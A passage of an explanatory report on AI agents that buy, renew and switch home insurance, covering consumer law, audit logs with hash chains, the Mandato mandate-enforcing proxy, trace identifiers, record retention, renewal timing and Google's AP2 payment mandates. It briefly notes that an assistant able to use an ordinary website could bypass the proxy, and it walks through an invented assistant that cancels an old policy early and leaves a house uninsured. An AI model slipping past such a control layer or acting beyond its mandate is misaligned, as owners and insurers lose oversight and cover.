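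The European Commission has proposed to loosen article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi says in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. The law firm Legance wrote in *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the package's GDPR component was still contested in May 2026.

The third law is the European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial contracts that consumers make at a distance. If a trader uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can ask for a human before the contract is made and, in justified cases, afterwards. The introductory notes in the text published by the Council of the EU say this is free of charge and suggest that it could include help with a renewal. The directive gives the consumer a right to an explanation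 from someone who works for the trader, but this doesn't require anyone to approve the purchase.

The right may not cover home insurance. It is part of the directive's rules on adequate explanations, which don't apply if another EU law has its own rules on the subject. The introductory notes name the Insurance Distribution Directive as one such law. The right more clearly covers a loan that falls outside the specialised credit laws. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the Irish version broadly, as a right to speak to a person when buying financial products, and doesn't mention an exception for insurance.

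Two other parts of the directive are more useful to someone whose assistant has bought the wrong home policy. She generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the cover she has already had. Withdrawing would not compensate her for a loss the policy doesn't cover, such as a fire on the third day. Traders must also not design their websites or apps to manipulate customers, and a large green Yes beside a faint grey No could break that rule.

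### The case for automation within limits

If people approve nearly everything, it may be better not to ask them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Software doesn't tire, and a mandate the homeowner wrote carefully in November may reflect her wishes better than a tap on her phone in December. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) adds that even reviewers with real discretion can introduce new inconsistencies and biases. Insurers already automate decisions with money at stake. According to TechSpot, Lemonade says automation handles about 55% of its claims.

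This is a strong argument against asking the homeowner to confirm every step, but a weaker one against asking her about the policy itself. The commands Anthropic tested were clearly dangerous from their text, but "Roof: 10 years" looks ordinary, and an automated check would need the inspection report to detect the error. The homeowner might spot it from memory. The testers also saw the dangerous command partway through a stream of routine prompts, whereas she buys home insurance once a year. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

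Limits can safely replace approval when they cover everything that could go wrong. A renewal comes close to meeting that condition if it is with the same insurer, on the same terms, uses answers she has already confirmed and costs less than $2,400. Her assistant could complete it and tell her afterwards. A new policy involves new wording and new answers, and no mandate can list every exclusion in advance. One prompt with the full comparison is then more useful than twenty about individual tool calls, and she is more likely to read it if her assistant hasn't already asked her many other questions.

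## What the record must be able to prove

Suppose the Massachusetts homeowner approved a $2,100 policy in December and her basement floods in March. She remembers seeing water-backup cover on her phone, but the insurer's system shows that she bought a policy without it. Her memory and the insurer's record could both be accurate if an error occurred between her phone and the insurer.

A system's log of its own actions is evidence only if it would convince someone who doesn't trust that system, such as a judge or the other side's lawyer. An entry such as `customer_confirmed: true` in an insurer's log is weak evidence that a homeowner saw a form, because her AI agent could have answered it.

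Getting a log admitted in court is usually easier than establishing what it proves. Under UETA, a court can't exclude a record solely because it is electronic, though the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws notes in its comment that the party offering it must still lay the usual foundation. Massachusetts courts also admit business records that a firm made in good faith in the ordinary course of its work.

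### A record of one purchase

The fields below would answer the main questions about the flood. The names and values are invented.

| Question | Fields | In the homeowner's case | Who can supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she ask for? | `instruction`, `mandate_id` | Her own words, the time and the signed mandate | Assistant |
| What did the insurer learn about the house? | `answers`, `answer_sources` | Roof from 2001, from the inspection report | Both |
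| What did the insurer offer? | `quote_id`, `quote_digest` | Q-58213 and a digest of all its terms | Both |
| Which wording applied? | `policy_form`, `endorsements` | The March 2026 edition, with no endorsements | Insurer |
| What did she see? | `screen_copy`, `shown_at` | The comparison exactly as her phone displayed it | Assistant |
| Who approved it? | `approved_by`, `approval_method`, `approved_digest` | The homeowner, by fingerprint, for one exact quote | Assistant |
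| Which software acted? | `model_version`, `host_version`, `tool_schema_version` | Exact versions, not "latest" | Both |
| What did the assistant send? | `request_sent`, `idempotency_key` | The whole `bind_policy` call | Assistant |
| What did the insurer do? | `request_received`, `policy_number`, `bound_terms` | The call as it arrived and the policy it produced | Insurer |
| Which entries belong together? | `trace_id` | One identifier on both sides | Both |

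Comparing the fields shows where the cover disappeared. If the screen copy lists water backup but the quote doesn't include it, the assistant misdescribed the quote. If the quote includes it but the bound terms don't, the insurer is at fault. If the cover is missing from all three, she approved a policy without it, and the remaining dispute is over how clearly the screen showed that it was missing.

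The screen copy is the field developers are most likely to leave out, because it is easier to store "form displayed" than the form itself. The model's version matters too, but running the same model again in March can't settle the dispute, because the same input can produce a different output and the vendor may have retired that version. The record therefore needs the messages the model produced in December. If she asks the assistant in March why it chose the policy, it will write a new explanation, which is weak evidence unless it is based on those messages.

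### How a hash chain exposes a change

The insurer could edit its log after the flood, and so could the company that runs the assistant. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and each code in the chain also covers the one before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \parallel r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$th record, $h_n$ is its code, and $\parallel$ means that the function takes the two items joined end to end.

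A toy function can show the effect. It starts with a code of 1. For each new record, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the record and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The three records are the premium, the deductible and the start date, with 15 January written as 115.

| Record | Original value | Code | Value after tampering | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 2,100 | 113 | 2,100 | 113 |
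| Deductible | 1,000 | 794 | 5,000 | 806 |
| Start date | 115 | 688 | 115 | 772 |

Changing the deductible also changes the code for the start date, although nobody edited that record. Anyone who kept the final code, 688, can tell that the history has changed. The toy function is easy to defeat, since a deductible of 1,997 would also give 794. Nobody has published a practical way to find a second record with the same code for a real function such as SHA-256.

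The chain offers little protection if the insurer keeps the only copy. The insurer could change the deductible, recalculate every later code and produce a valid chain that ends in 772 instead of 688. Someone outside the insurer therefore has to hold the original final code, 688. The insurer could return the latest code along with the policy number, or have an independent timestamping service sign it. An outside copy also stops the insurer from deleting the last few records unnoticed, since the shortened chain would otherwise still pass every check.

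No chain can show that an entry was true when the system made it. If the assistant guessed that the roof was ten years old, the chain preserves the guess unchanged. It also can't reveal that an event went unrecorded. If the insurer's sales agent promised water-backup cover in a chat that the insurer didn't log, the numbering has no gap.

### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, August 2026) combines a hash chain with the kind of signed mandate described earlier. Its design puts a proxy between the AI agent and the MCP servers the agent uses. The agent connects to the proxy as if the proxy were the insurer's server, and the proxy forwards only the calls that the mandate allows.

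The principal's mandate lists the permitted tools, limits their inputs and can cap total spending. It also states whether each kind of call may run automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. The homeowner might let `request_quote` run automatically, require confirmation for `bind_policy` and forbid `cancel_policy`. The proxy applies fixed rules, without a language model, and blocks anything the mandate doesn't cover.

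These rules can only test the tool's inputs. The example `bind_policy` call didn't include the deductible, so Mandato could enforce her $2,400 price limit but not her $1,000 deductible limit. The insurer would first have to add the deductible to the tool's inputs.

For every decision, including refusals, the proxy records the time, the call, the exact mandate, the outcome and the result of each test. It chains these records and periodically has an outside service timestamp a single code covering a whole batch of them. If the principal later ratifies an act, the proxy adds a new record and leaves the old one unchanged. An auditor can check the chain against the timestamps without trusting whoever runs the proxy.

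Racioppi argues that the log will also be complete, because the servers accept connections only from the proxy. That condition is realistic for an insurer's staff assistant, since the insurer controls both ends. The homeowner would need every insurer she might buy from to reject requests that didn't come through her proxy, and they have no obvious reason to do so. An assistant that can use an ordinary website could also bypass the proxy. The design would also need some updating, because one of its conditions ties a mandate to a session, and MCP removed sessions in July.

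The paper gives a plan for evaluating Mandato but no results, and Racioppi says the system is still under construction. One target is for the proxy to add a delay of no more than 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Another is for every call that reaches a server to have a log record, even when parts of the system crash during the test. Racioppi also plans to measure how long an outsider needs to check a million records and how often people abandon a request for confirmation.

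Racioppi acknowledges two weaknesses. An operator can suppress records before the next timestamp, so if a proxy timestamps at midnight, the afternoon's entries are exposed until then. A call can also satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea. The paper's view that ordinary logs are "nearly worthless in a dispute" seems too strong, given how readily courts accept business records. Ordinary logs are weakest when the firm that kept them is accused of changing them.

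### Joining the two sides' logs

Reconstructing the purchase requires both the assistant's log, which contains the instruction, the screen and the approval, and the insurer's log, which contains the request as it arrived, the policy form and the bound terms. Under section 15 of UETA, an automatic acknowledgment from the insurer's server proves that something arrived, but does not by itself prove that the insurer received the same terms the assistant sent. The insurer should therefore return a digest of the terms it bound. The assistant can compare it with the digest the homeowner approved and find the missing cover in December, when it is still easy to fix.

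In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) team deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which servers use to send diagnostic messages to clients. The feature will work for at least another twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Anyone who needs evidence loses little, since the messages were meant to help developers find faults. The suggested replacement for remote servers is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about how software runs.

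The July revision also fixed the names of the fields in which a request carries trace identifiers. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind this change explains that if developers chose their own names, traces would break and logs would no longer match up. The format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard:

```text
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
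```

The first pair of digits is the version. The long code identifies the whole trace and normally stays the same as the request passes from the assistant to the insurer's server and on to its pricing engine and policy system. The shorter code identifies the caller's current step and changes with each step. The last pair indicates whether the caller may have recorded the step. An investigator can search every system for the long code instead of matching entries by clocks that may disagree by several minutes.

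Trace identifiers are particularly useful after a timeout. MCP requires the client to resend a lost request under a new `id`, but if the assistant's software keeps the same trace, the two attempts still appear together. A quote on Monday and a purchase on Thursday will probably have different traces, so the record needs the quote number to connect them.

These identifiers are weak proof. W3C warns that the recording flag doesn't guarantee that anyone kept the data, and that an attacker can forge identifiers to make records collide. A service may also start a new trace when a request comes from outside, so the trace may break between the assistant's log and the insurer's. The standard bars personal information from the trace fields, so they don't identify the homeowner. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a design document for AI agents on shared servers, suggests sending separate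 identifiers for the AI agent and the user who delegated authority to it. Any caller could write those identifiers too, so proof of authority has to come from a signed mandate.

### How long the law requires records to last

Section 12 of UETA determines what counts as keeping a record. The Massachusetts General Court's version, *Retention requirements*, accepts an electronic record if it accurately reflects the information in its final form and "remains accessible for later reference". It sets no retention period of its own. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws notes that a company may replace its technology at least once every five to ten years, so a log that only retired software can read wouldn't qualify.

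The section also excludes information whose only purpose is to send or receive a record. An insurer could put trace identifiers in that category and delete them. The official comment advises keeping such details anyway, because nobody knows in advance what will matter.

Retention periods come from other laws and vary a great deal. The New York Insurance Department's *Standards of Records Retention by Insurance Companies* (1996) requires insurers to keep the application, the policy forms and whatever else is necessary for "reconstructing the solicitation, rating, and underwriting". For a policy that an AI agent sold, that arguably includes the agent's messages. The insurer must hold firms that act for it to the same rules, but this duty doesn't cover a personal agent, which acts for the customer. Insurance agencies have much lighter duties, according to *NY Cybersecurity Regulation* by Big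 I New York, a trade association for insurance agents. It adds that lawyers recommend keeping client records for seven years because customers have six years to sue.

The Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation requires computer records to be archived in a way that prevents later alteration, but it doesn't require insurers to keep notes on quotes that never led to a completed application. If the homeowner later suspects that her assistant passed over a better policy, the assistant's log may be the only record of the quotes it rejected.

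| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| New York, insurers | Policy record | Six calendar years after the policy ends, or until the state files its examination report, if later |
| New York, agencies | Fee agreements, premium accounts and pay disclosures | Three years |
| Rhode Island, insurers | Home policy file, including any binder | The policy term plus four years |
| Rhode Island, producers | Work papers and written communications for each policy sold | The current year plus four |
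| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Six months |
| US securities brokers | Order records; main ledgers | Three years; six years |

The retention period in Massachusetts is less clear. NAIC's *State Laws on Records Maintenance* (2024), a chart by the association of American state insurance regulators, lists a two-year rule there for written complaints to agents and brokers, but no general period for home policy records. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Property Casualty Examination Standards and Massachusetts Authorities* tells examiners to check compliance with state retention rules, but cites no Massachusetts law on that point. The edition dates from 2011, so it isn't conclusive. An insurer that also operates in New York would be sensible to apply New York's period everywhere.

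The AI Act's logging duties, like its rules on human oversight, cover systems that price life or health insurance or assess a borrower's creditworthiness, but not systems that price home insurance. Article 12 requires the covered systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and companies that use the systems, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is very short for life insurance, where a wrong answer may be discovered only when the family makes a claim.

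None of the three articles requires a hash chain. Racioppi treats provable completeness as the decisive property under article 12, but the article's wording does not go that far. A July amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk rules, giving companies more time to prepare. The rules for the group that includes insurance and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

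American securities brokers face stricter rules on the form of their records. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, a broker must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that can recreate the original after any change. Such a system must log every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it. An order record must also note whether the customer entered the order electronically, but it has no separate entry for an order that the customer's AI agent sent.

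### The objection from data protection

A record this full is a risk because a thief could copy everything in it at once, which could include the homeowner's conversation, her inspection report and a list of her house's weak points. The assistant may have read fifty emails to find the age of the roof. If she lived in Dublin, the GDPR would require companies to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it.

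The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period for keeping personal data. It lets a company refuse a request to erase data that it must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Irish law generally allows six years to sue on a contract. An insurer could therefore justify keeping the purchase record for the life of the policy plus six years and a short margin, but it would struggle to justify keeping the other 49 emails after the purchase. Massachusetts also generally allows six years for contract claims, although its standard fire policy gives the customer only two years from the loss to sue the insurer.

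Removing a record breaks a hash chain, so the usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only its hash inside, which is roughly what Racioppi proposes for sensitive inputs. The company can then delete the data without breaking the chain. A plain hash of a roof's age would still reveal the age, because anyone could hash every age from 0 to 100 and look for a match. The software therefore has to add a long random number to the data before hashing, and delete that number along with the data.

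The homeowner can keep her own copy for as long as she likes, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household records. Her assistant should give her the purchase record as a file when it buys the policy. Otherwise she may lose her best evidence when she switches assistants, perhaps years before the insurer questions the age of her roof.

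## Changing, renewing and cancelling a policy

An AI agent that buys a policy works from one set of facts over a few days, but one that manages a policy for years needs authority that lasts while prices, terms and the customer's life change. Suppose the Massachusetts homeowner takes a job abroad and leaves her house empty from September. Unless the insurer agrees otherwise in writing, the standard fire policy in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 99* doesn't cover losses once a small residential building has been unoccupied for more than 60 days in a row. It also excludes losses while something she controls or knows about has made the house riskier. If her assistant renews using last year's answers, she could pay for a policy that won't cover a fire.

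### Which changes need fresh consent

| Act | What changes | Should the homeowner consent again? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | One or more terms of a policy in force | Yes, unless she asked for that exact change |
| Extension on the same terms | The end date, and the premium for the extra time | No, if her mandate allows it and her answers are still true |
| Renewal on new terms | The dates, and perhaps the price, deductible or wording | Yes, for any change outside limits she has already set |
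| Switch to another insurer | The insurer, the wording and the answers it relies on | Yes, every time |

Some endorsements are harmless, such as adding a new mortgage lender's name, but removing water-backup cover to save $80 could cost the policyholder thousands if the basement floods.

In Britain, a broker could move a customer to a different insurer and still call it a renewal, because *ICOBS 6.5 Renewals* in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) Handbook counts a policy carried forward with "the same insurance intermediary or the same insurer" as a renewal. An assistant should compare the insurer's name and the policy wording with last year's, whatever the offer is called.

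In Massachusetts, an insurer that reduces the cover in a policy issued under section 99 must attach a printed notice explaining the reduction. Without that notice, the old cover stays in force. An assistant that gets the renewal offer through a tool may never see a printed notice, so the insurer should also return the changes as data.

### Nine days without cover

In this invented example, the homeowner's old policy runs until 12:01 a.m. on 15 January 2027, and her assistant tries to replace it shortly before then.

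| Date | What happens | Is the house insured? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The old insurer sends the assistant a renewal offer of $2,480 | Yes |
| 20 December | A new insurer offers $2,100 from 6 January and marks the application "accepted, subject to inspection" | Yes |
| 21 December | The assistant treats this as a bound policy and asks the old insurer to cancel from 6 January | Yes |
| 6 January | The old policy ends, but the new insurer is still waiting for photographs | No |
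| 14 January | The homeowner sends the photographs, and the insurer binds cover from the next day | No |
| 15 January | The new policy starts | Yes |

The old policy would have lasted until the minute the new one began if the assistant had not cancelled it. The early cancellation saved at most about $55 in premium.

If the kitchen burns on 10 January, she probably has no claim against either insurer. Under the standard form, the old insurer must cancel whenever the customer asks. If the insurer cancels, it must give her five days' written notice, or ten if she hasn't paid, and give her mortgage lender 20 days' written notice. The form doesn't require notice to the lender when the customer cancels, so the lender might not catch the mistake either.

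The owner did win in the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Brooks v. Hanover Insurance* (1987). A house in Scituate burned ten days after its policy expired, causing $23,291.74 of damage. Hanover had ended its contract with the insurance agency that sold the policy, and nobody told the owner that the policy wouldn't be renewed. The court made Hanover pay because it hadn't given the notice of non-renewal that state law requires. The homeowner whose own assistant ended her policy couldn't use that argument, because her insurer had offered to renew it.

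A safer order would be:

1. Keep the old policy and its renewal offer open.
2. Complete the new insurer's checks, including any inspection.
3. Show the homeowner the full comparison and get her approval.
4. Bind the new policy to start at the minute the old one ends.
5. Look up the new policy in the insurer's system and check its dates and terms against what she approved.
6. Send the new policy's details to her mortgage lender.
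7. Tell the old insurer not to renew.

The assistant also needs a fallback in case the fifth step isn't finished a few days before the old policy ends. The renewal offer is $80 over the homeowner's $2,400 limit, so following the limit strictly would then leave the house uninsured. Her mandate could allow the assistant to spend up to, say, $2,600, but only to prevent a gap in coverage. She could cancel that policy later for a partial refund, though the insurer may keep somewhat more than a proportional share of the premium.

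During the new policy's first 60 days, the standard form doesn't limit the grounds on which the insurer can cancel. After that, the insurer can cancel only on six grounds, such as non-payment or fraud. The 60-day period also restarts on each anniversary, so renewing the old policy wouldn't avoid this risk, but a new insurer is more likely to discover something it dislikes about the house. The assistant should keep checking for cancellation notices until mid-March.

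### Two policies at once

Suppose the assistant binds the new policy correctly, but the old insurer's system rejects its request not to renew. The old policy then renews automatically, and the homeowner owes $4,580 for two policies.

She can't collect twice for the same damage. Under the standard form, each insurer pays in proportion to the amount it insures. If the old policy insures the house for $500,000 and the new one for $450,000, a $95,000 fire would be split like this, before deductibles:

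$$95{,}000 \times \frac{500{,}000}{950{,}000} = 50{,}000 \qquad\qquad 95{,}000 \times \frac{450{,}000}{950{,}000} = 45{,}000$$

She may also have to pay two deductibles and wait for two adjusters. The form lets an insurer prohibit other insurance through an endorsement, so buying the second policy might breach the first.

Still, a short overlap is usually better than a gap. Nine days of double cover would cost her about $60, but she could lose the house if it were uninsured for that long. If the assistant can't confirm that the new policy is in force, it should keep the old one.

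### A mandate that lasts for years

The earlier mandate rule checks whether a single act is within the homeowner's limits. A mandate to manage her policy must also address gradual change.

The mandate should have an end date, so that she has to decide periodically whether she still wants the assistant to act. The date should fall after the renewal is complete, because a mandate that expired on 10 January could leave the assistant unable to finish a switch it had already started. When the mandate ends, the assistant should lose its authority, but the policy should continue.

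A percentage limit on price increases isn't enough by itself, because the increases compound. If the premium starts at $2,100 and the mandate allows 10% a year, the assistant could accept $2,310, then $2,541, and $3,382 by the fifth increase. It should measure each increase from the last price the homeowner personally approved, and keep the fixed ceiling as well. It should also question a sharp price drop, because the insurer may have removed some cover.

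Other changes should reopen consent whatever the price:

- a lower limit on the house, a higher deductible or a lost endorsement
- a new exclusion, or a new duty such as shutting off the water
- a different insurer, even one in the same group
- a change in her life that makes an old answer wrong, such as taking a tenant

Revocation has to take effect at the insurer as well as in the assistant. If the customer deletes the app from her phone on 3 January, a copy running on the vendor's servers might still have a valid token and renew the policy on the 14th. The insurer should therefore let her cancel the token directly and confirm that it no longer works.

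She also needs to redirect her notices. Otherwise the insurer could keep sending renewal offers to an assistant she had stopped using, and she would hear nothing, like the owner in *Brooks*.

### Whether notice to an AI agent counts

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 193P* requires a home insurer that doesn't intend to renew a policy to give at least 45 days' written notice, with specific reasons. For a policy that ends on 15 January, the deadline is 1 December. The insurer may send the notice to the insurance agent or broker (the "producer") who arranged the policy, and must do so if the producer issued it on the insurer's behalf. The producer then has 15 days to send the customer a copy, unless the producer has already replaced the insurance. The customer might therefore not hear until 16 December, 30 days before the policy ends.

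This can happen to customers who have done nothing wrong. United Policyholders' *Massachusetts insurance companies canceling homeowners policies using drone aerial photos* (2025) describes a homeowner, D'Entremont, who received a 45-day notice although he had never filed a claim with his insurer. His daughter suspected that aerial images were the reason but hadn't confirmed it. An assistant that started looking for new cover the day the notice arrived would help in a case like this.

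Notice to an AI agent that arranged the policy does not seem to be enough under section 193P, though an insurer might argue that the agent counts as the broker. The section relies on a producer with a legal duty to pass the notice on. A personal agent has no such duty under the statute, and its software might file the notice as junk.

The US Supreme Court's 1883 decision in *Grace v. American Central Insurance Company* also supports the homeowner. An insurer told a broker in the morning that it was ending a fire policy, and the property burned that night or early the next morning, before the customers knew. The policy described whoever obtained it as the customers' agent, but the court held that this covered only obtaining the policy. The broker's role ended once the customers had the policy, so notice to him wasn't notice to them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that she authorised only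 to buy a policy in January can't receive a cancellation notice for her in June.

Her argument is weaker if the assistant has a standing mandate to manage the policy. The contract's wording can also change the result. In *Royal Ins Co. v. Wight* (vLex), a federal appeals court refused to apply *Grace* to a policy with different terms. The insurer could also point out that UETA allows a person to receive an electronic record even if no individual knows it has arrived. That argument is strongest if she chose the assistant's inbox as her address for notices.

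Until a court decides this, an insurer should send any notice that could end cover to both the assistant and the homeowner, which takes one extra email or letter. The homeowner's mandate should also require the assistant to forward these notices immediately, even if the problem looks solvable without the homeowner's help.

### British rules on renewal

British insurers must show the new premium so that customers can easily compare it with last year's, and must say whether the policy will renew automatically. They must also prompt customers to check their cover and, from the fourth renewal, tell them they may find a better price elsewhere. The FCA Handbook requires insurers to present this information in a way that draws the consumer's attention to it. An insurer that sends it only to software would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

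Under the FCA Handbook's *ICOBS 6A.6 Cancellation of automatic renewal*, customers can turn off automatic renewal at any time without charge, except for health and pet insurance. The insurer must let them do this through, at a minimum, every method it offers for buying a new policy. An insurer that sells policies through an MCP tool would therefore apparently have to let customers turn off automatic renewal through one too.

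Since January 2022, British home and car insurers also can't charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer. The ban targets "price walking", which means raising prices each year for customers who are unlikely to leave. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) found that existing home insurance customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the reforms and £49.17 more afterwards. The researchers, who work for the FCA, don't think the remaining gap necessarily shows widespread price walking. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices overall.

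### Rights to withdraw

A customer who quickly discovers a bad switch may be able to undo it. Under the FCA Handbook's *ICOBS 7 Cancellation*, British consumers generally have 14 days to cancel a home policy and 30 days to cancel a pure protection policy, such as life insurance. The insurer may charge for the cover already provided but must return the rest of the premium within 30 days.

The cancellation period starts when the parties make the contract or when the consumer receives the terms, whichever is later. Suppose an assistant buys a policy and receives the terms on 20 December, but doesn't show them to its owner until 5 January. Her right to cancel has already expired if the assistant's receipt counts as hers, but otherwise she still has two weeks.

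The EU rules are similar. Directive 2023/2673 (*Amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts concluded at a distance*, 2023) applies its withdrawal right to non-life insurance, which includes home policies. According to Mondaq's *Distance marketing reforms finalised*, the withdrawal period doesn't expire if nobody has told the consumer about the right in a durable form, such as an email she can keep. Member states may bar insurers from charging customers who withdraw.

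It is less clear whether each renewal brings a new right to withdraw. The directive's introductory notes treat later operations under an initial agreement as part of that agreement, but adding a new element counts as an additional contract. A renewal on unchanged terms looks more like part of the initial agreement, while an endorsement that adds a new kind of cover might be an additional contract.

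For contracts made through an online interface, the trader must also provide a withdrawal function. Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) gives the required label as "withdraw from contract here", or equally clear words. The function must be prominent and available throughout the withdrawal period. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the consumer sends a statement and confirms it, and the trader returns an acknowledgement that includes the statement's content, date and time.

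According to the summary, one aim is to make withdrawing from a contract no more burdensome than entering it. An insurer that sells through a `bind_policy` tool should therefore also offer a withdrawal tool, as well as a button for people. The assistant should still ask its owner before using that tool, because withdrawing from the new policy doesn't bring back the old one and could leave her with no cover.

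### The experience with energy switching

Britain already has some experience with services that repeatedly change household contracts for customers. Automatic energy switching services, which began in 2016, monitored the market and moved customers to other gas and electricity suppliers. About 300,000 people used them in 2019. Which?'s *Is energy autoswitching right for you* (2020) reported that they accounted for only 2% of people who switched.

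The quality of energy autoswitching services varied a lot. Citizens Advice's *Energy autoswitcher customers not always getting the best deals* found that some services compared fewer than 15 of about 70 suppliers, and that some customers paid £70 a year more than they would have if they had found a good deal themselves. With other services the difference was only £5. The charity also saw services fail to cancel a switch, leaving the customer with an unwanted supplier or an exit fee.

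The blog Green Barrel reports that three energy suppliers blocked hundreds of switches started by the services Flipper and Switchd, until the regulator, Ofgem, made them accept the transfers. Flipper later closed. Utility Week reports that 18,000 Flipper customers had been affected by the process that moves people to a new supplier when theirs fails.

In Energy Live News' *Thousands on costly energy tariffs with auto switching* (2024), the supplier Octopus Energy estimated that switching services might have put as many as 20,000 people on more expensive tariffs that year. Many didn't know they were enrolled, some because they had forgotten signing up. One deal cost £90 more than going directly to the same supplier. Octopus competes for these customers, so its estimate calls for some caution, but the forgotten enrolments are a good reason to put an end date on a mandate.

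Insurance is harder to switch safely than gas, which is the same whoever sells it and keeps flowing if a switch fails. Two home policies at the same price can cover very different losses, and a badly timed switch can leave the house uninsured.

### Customers who never shop around

People who renew every year without comparing prices have the most to gain. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reported the FCA's estimate that about six million British home and car insurance customers could save £1.2 billion a year if they paid the average price for their risk. That is about £200 each, but the gain should be smaller now because the estimate predates the 2022 pricing rules.

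In *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects AI agents to compare products at renewal and eventually switch customers within limits the customers have set. The insurance technology company Open plans to put switching and renewals on "auto-pilot". In a survey for the review, 20% of British adults said they would probably or definitely use AI that acted on its own towards goals they had set. But only 8% of those who had recently shopped for or taken out home insurance had used AI to help.

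Mills also discusses "hyper-switching", in which AI agents rapidly move customers between products. Insurers might respond with loyalty schemes and bundles, which could make prices harder to compare. Switching savings accounts doesn't create a gap in cover, but banks' funding could become less stable if many agents moved deposits at once.

Insurers may also cut cover to compete on price. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the British pricing reforms had improved or reduced quality. Average claim payments stayed stable and cover limits rose, but so did compulsory deductibles in car insurance. Fairer Finance, which criticises the evaluation, cites research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies tripled. It also argues that customers can't reliably find out how an insurer will treat them when they claim. An AI agent might therefore give more weight to price, which is easy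 to compare.

Every switch also requires a new application, which is another chance to misstate the roof's age. The homeowner's mandate should therefore allow a switch only if it saves a minimum amount, perhaps $200, and the new cover is at least as good on every term she has listed. Her assistant can then bring her one comparison a year. If she ignores it, as someone who never shops around may well do, the assistant should renew the existing policy if it is still within her limits.

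## Paying the premium and bearing the loss

Renewing or switching a policy also moves money. Whether the customer authorised the payment is a separate question from whether the payment bought the right contract.

Suppose the Massachusetts homeowner's old policy ends on 15 January. Her assistant pays $2,100 for a new one but asks for a start date of 15 February. On 20 January a kitchen fire does $60,000 of damage. A policy that started on 15 January would have paid $59,000 after her $1,000 deductible. If the insurer agrees to refund the $2,100, she is still uninsured for the fire and $56,900 worse off than if the assistant had got the date right.

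| | The policy is right | The policy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She authorised the payment | Nothing to correct | Her bank has little reason to refund her, so she has to get the policy corrected |
| She didn't authorise the payment | A refund could cost her cover that she wants | She can ask the bank for a refund and the insurer to undo the policy |

If the assistant buys the right policy with the wrong card, the customer should give the insurer another card before disputing the charge. Otherwise the insurer may cancel the policy for non-payment.

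### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that a seller and a payment company could check what a customer had allowed an AI agent to buy. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the customer is away. Google donated the protocol that month to the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*).

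AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed records. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant, here the insurer, that the customer approved the purchase. A Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that she approved the payment. Each is "closed" if it covers one exact purchase and "open" if it sets limits for a later one. Older descriptions of AP2 call the approval of an exact purchase a Cart Mandate and the approval of limits an Intent Mandate.

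When the homeowner is present, a purchase works like this:

1. Her assistant picks a quote, and the insurer signs a checkout, a record of what it is selling and at what price.
2. The assistant gets her payment options from a credential provider, the company that holds her payment details.
3. The assistant prepares both closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, so neither works for a different purchase.
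4. A "trusted surface" shows her the details and obtains her approval and signature. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The insurer checks the Checkout Mandate against what it signed, and its payment processor takes the money.
7. The insurer and the processor return signed receipts.

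If she will be away, she approves open mandates in advance. The assistant later finds a policy and signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the insurer and the credential provider check them against her limits. An open Payment Mandate might contain the following, with invented values and a description in place of the key and the digest:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
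    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 240000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "insurer_1", "name": "Example Home Insurance" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "digest of the open Checkout Mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the assistant's public key" },
  "exp": 1800057600
}
```

`vct` gives the type and version of the mandate. The three constraints cap the payment at $2,400, name the insurer and tie the payment to her open Checkout Mandate. `cnf` restricts the mandate to her assistant, and `exp` ends it on 16 January 2027. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines limits on the card or account, the payment date, the number of repeat payments and the total budget.

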